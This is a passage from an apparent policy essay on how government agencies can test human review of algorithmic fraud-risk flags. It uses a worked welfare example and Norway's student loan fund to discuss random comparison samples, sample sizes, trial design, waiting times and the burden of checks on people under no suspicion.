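Some systems, including the Home Office's immigration tool, require officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, which gives them an incentive to accept. Requiring reasons for acceptance too would remove that incentive. At two minutes each, explaining every decision on the 6,100 flagged claims in the worked example would take about 200 hours. Officials might soon paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for one fact in the file that the score did not use would make this harder, especially if a supervisor sometimes checked that the fact was there. The nearest experiment is only modestly encouraging, because making pilots accountable for their performance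 did not significantly reduce their errors.

A limit on caseload gives officials time to look for evidence against the score. Reading those 6,100 claims takes 610 hours at six minutes each, and about 1,730 hours at 17 minutes. An agency without the extra staff can instead raise the score at which claims are sent for review, but reviewers will then miss some of the wrong claims they used to catch. More time helps only if officials can use it, for example to telephone the claimant. An agency could test whether more time helps by randomly varying the daily target from week to week and investigating a sample of the decisions made under each target.

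Telling reviewers how their cases turned out seems the most obvious improvement, since call screeners in Allegheny County once worked without learning what happened to families. To be useful, this feedback has to include some dropped cases that the agency investigated anyway. Otherwise reviewers learn only about the cases they kept. The first reviewer in the worked example would hear about 980 correct claims they had kept by mistake and none of the 120 wrong ones they had dropped, and might reasonably conclude that they should drop more.

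Lånekassen, the Norwegian fund, offers one encouraging example from public administration, although the example did not involve a risk score. In 2016 the fund checked its decisions on grants for parents, a complicated area that staff handle manually, and found a great deal to improve. It acted on the findings, and a second check in 2018 gave what it calls a very positive result. The fund gives no error rates for either year, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from telling staff about their mistakes.

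### Why hit rates cannot replace a random sample

All these changes alter how officials judge a case. A random comparison sample lets the agency check whether they judge cases correctly and what they miss because the score didn't flag it. The sample is easily biased, so the agency should draw the cases before anyone looks at them, investigate every one as it would a flagged case, and keep the results separate from those of other cases. If staff can skip cases that look dull, as Senegal's tax inspectors could, the sample is no longer random.

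Results from targeted checks are poor evidence about people who were not selected. Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2025* describes a check of 1,255 students who had received a supplement for people whose disability prevents them from working alongside their studies, and who had also earned a certain amount. After review, 58% kept the supplement. Another 38% could not show that their income was compatible with it, or did not reply. The review clearly mattered, because more than half of the flagged students had done nothing wrong. But the 38% figure is a poor guide to the supplement's other recipients, because Lånekassen had picked these students for their earnings.

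### Norway's checks on where students live

Norway's student loan fund can turn part of a loan into a grant for students who live away from their parents. Each year it asks some of these students to prove where they lived, usually with a lease. In 2018 it used machine learning to choose 25,000 students to check. It found as many discrepancies as the year before while checking a little over half as many people.

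This result is promising, but it compares two different years, and students' behaviour may have changed or staff may have judged leases more strictly. The fund later reported using both machine learning and random selection from 2017 to 2019. Comparing model-selected and randomly selected students in the same year's check would be a much better test, but the fund's account of the 2018 check gives only one combined result. In its report for 2019, the fund repeats word for word the sentence about nearly halving the checks, although it checked 25,000 students in both years, so this doesn't count as a second success.

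The fund now selects students mostly at random. In 2025, it used fixed criteria to exclude students who seemed less likely to live with their parents, then drew about 25,000 at random from the rest. About 96% sent adequate documents, and 1% had their claims partly approved. The remaining 3%, or roughly 750 students, did not qualify as living away from home.

This estimate has a margin of error of only about 0.2 percentage points for the group the fund sampled from, but it can't show how many of the students removed at the start were living at home. Checking a few thousand of those students as well would reveal what the criteria miss.

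The 3% is also only an approximate measure of the share of students who gave false information, because most of the 750 failed for sending no documents. A student who had moved out but ignored the request counts the same as one who never left home. A model trained on these results could partly learn to predict who ignores official messages. Checking a random hundred of the students who didn't reply, by telephone or through other records, would show how serious this problem is.

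The 2025 check converted about 50 million kroner back into ordinary loans, less than in the years with machine learning. Lånekassen notes that the difference may have other causes. The total depends on both how much each student had borrowed and how well the fund chose whom to check.

Lånekassen still uses machine learning, but with milder consequences for students. It says that a model trained on past residence checks selects students for reminders to state correctly where they live, and that AI does not decide applications. A student flagged by mistake therefore gets a message instead of an investigation. The reminders make the model's accuracy harder to measure, because if they work, the flagged students will look honest in the next check and the model will seem to have been wrong about them. The fund could avoid this by leaving a random few of the flagged students without a reminder.

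### How many unflagged cases to check

In the worked example, the score leaves 93,900 claims unflagged, of which 800 are wrong. The agency doesn't know the 800, but it can estimate it:

estimated missed claims = unflagged claims × (wrong claims in the sample ÷ sample size).

If it investigates 2,000 unflagged claims and finds 17 wrong, the estimate is 93,900 × 17 ÷ 2,000, or about 800. The table shows how much such estimates would typically vary.

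| Unflagged claims checked | Wrong claims expected | Likely range for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 40 to 1,560 |
| 2,000 | 17 | 420 to 1,180 |
| 8,000 | 68 | 610 to 990 |

Checking four times as many claims only halves the uncertainty, which depends mostly on how many wrong claims the sample contains. To get within about a quarter of the true figure, the agency needs to find roughly 60 wrong claims. That takes about 7,200 checks when 0.85% of claims are wrong, 3,000 when 2% are, and 250 when 20% are. Finding none in a small sample is weak reassurance, because zero wrong claims in 500 is still compatible with a rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 560 missed claims.

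When base rates are low, investigators' own mistakes distort the estimate more. If they wrongly recorded a problem in 1% of correct claims, the 2,000 checks would produce about 20 false findings on top of the 17 true ones, more than doubling the estimate. Someone who doesn't know how the agency selected the claim should therefore re-examine every problem found in a random sample, which takes little work because there are so few.

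An agency can save some work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed problems are probably most common. It must then give those cases less weight in the total.

### Trying out a review stage

The best time to test a new review stage is before it has any effect. While every flagged case still goes to an investigator, reviewers can record which ones they would drop, and the investigations will show whether they were right. The test causes no extra investigations. In the worked example, the agency would learn that the first reviewer correctly dropped 3,920 claims and mistakenly dropped 120. It could never learn this once the reviewer's decisions took effect.

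To compare two versions of the review, such as showing and hiding the score, the agency should assign flagged cases to them at random. If reviewers clear 80% of correct claims under one version and 85% under the other, reliably detecting the difference takes about 900 correct claims per group. That means about 1,130 flagged claims per group if a fifth of them are wrong. Reviewers who handle both versions may carry habits from one to the other. Assigning each team to a single version avoids this but needs many more cases, because teams differ.

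The investigators who establish the outcome should see neither the score nor the reviewer's decision. DWP's comparison of its model with random selection doesn't meet this condition. If investigators need to know what to look for, someone can pass on the specific question, such as whether a former partner still lives at the address. Two investigators should also judge some of the same cases separately to check how often they disagree, because a trial can't measure reviewers' errors well if investigators often disagree.

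The agency should then report, for each group of claimants, how many correct claims the reviewers kept, how many wrong ones they dropped and how long people waited. Overall averages can hide large differences between groups, and so can small samples. A group that makes up a tenth of the claims would contribute only about 90 correct ones to each version, enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points but not one much smaller. Amsterdam's pilot had this problem with a similar total number of cases. To measure the effect on a particular small group, an agency has to run the trial for longer or include more of that group's cases.

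Reviewers may take more care during a trial, or less if they know their decisions don't count yet. After launch, the agency should therefore keep investigating a random sample of the cases reviewers drop.

### Delay and divided responsibility

More review can make people wait longer, which is a serious objection when they need the money for rent. But a quick first review can shorten the average wait by sparing people a slow investigation. Suppose the first review in the worked example takes two days and an investigation takes 20. Without the review, the 4,900 people with correct flagged claims wait a combined 98,000 days. With it, all of them wait two days and 980 wait another 20, for a total of 29,400 days. Those 980 people wait 22 days instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the review has no backlog.

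Paying people while their cases are checked removes most of the problem of delayed support. Norway's student loan fund pays students first and then checks where they lived, so nobody goes without support while they wait. However, students who fail the check end up with more debt than they expected.

Another objection is that each reviewer may rely on the next. It should help if each reviewer records a separate decision with their name and reasons, and claimants need one official who answers for the final result. But even a reviewer who works alone may be less careful if someone else will look at the case later. An agency could test this by randomly choosing half of the cases for a second review, telling the first reviewer which cases will get one, and comparing how many inserted test cases the first reviewer misses in each half.

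### Checking people under no suspicion

Random checks burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect. In Norway's 2025 check, about 24,000 students had to prove claims that were true. NewsInEnglish.no's *State probes suspected student loan swindles* describes a check in which the student loan fund wrote to an estimated 50,000 students.

To estimate a rate of 3% to within half a percentage point, the fund would have to check only about 4,500 students. It checks more because it thinks it is important for students to know that it checks. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't justify 25,000 letters for an agency that only wants to know how well its score works.

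Defenders of random checks can also point out that a flag is often weak grounds for suspicion. In the worked example, four out of five flagged people have done nothing wrong, and a score may keep selecting people from the same groups. Random checks at least give everyone the same chance of being selected, and without them the agency can't tell whether the burden it places on flagged people achieves anything.

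These replies are much stronger when an agency asks for a copy of a lease than when it searches someone's home. An agency could start with records it already holds and contact only the people whose records leave doubt, though it would then miss problems that the records don't show. In child protection, finding the truth may require visiting a family that no one suspects, so outside evidence such as hospital records may be the most that an agency can reasonably use.
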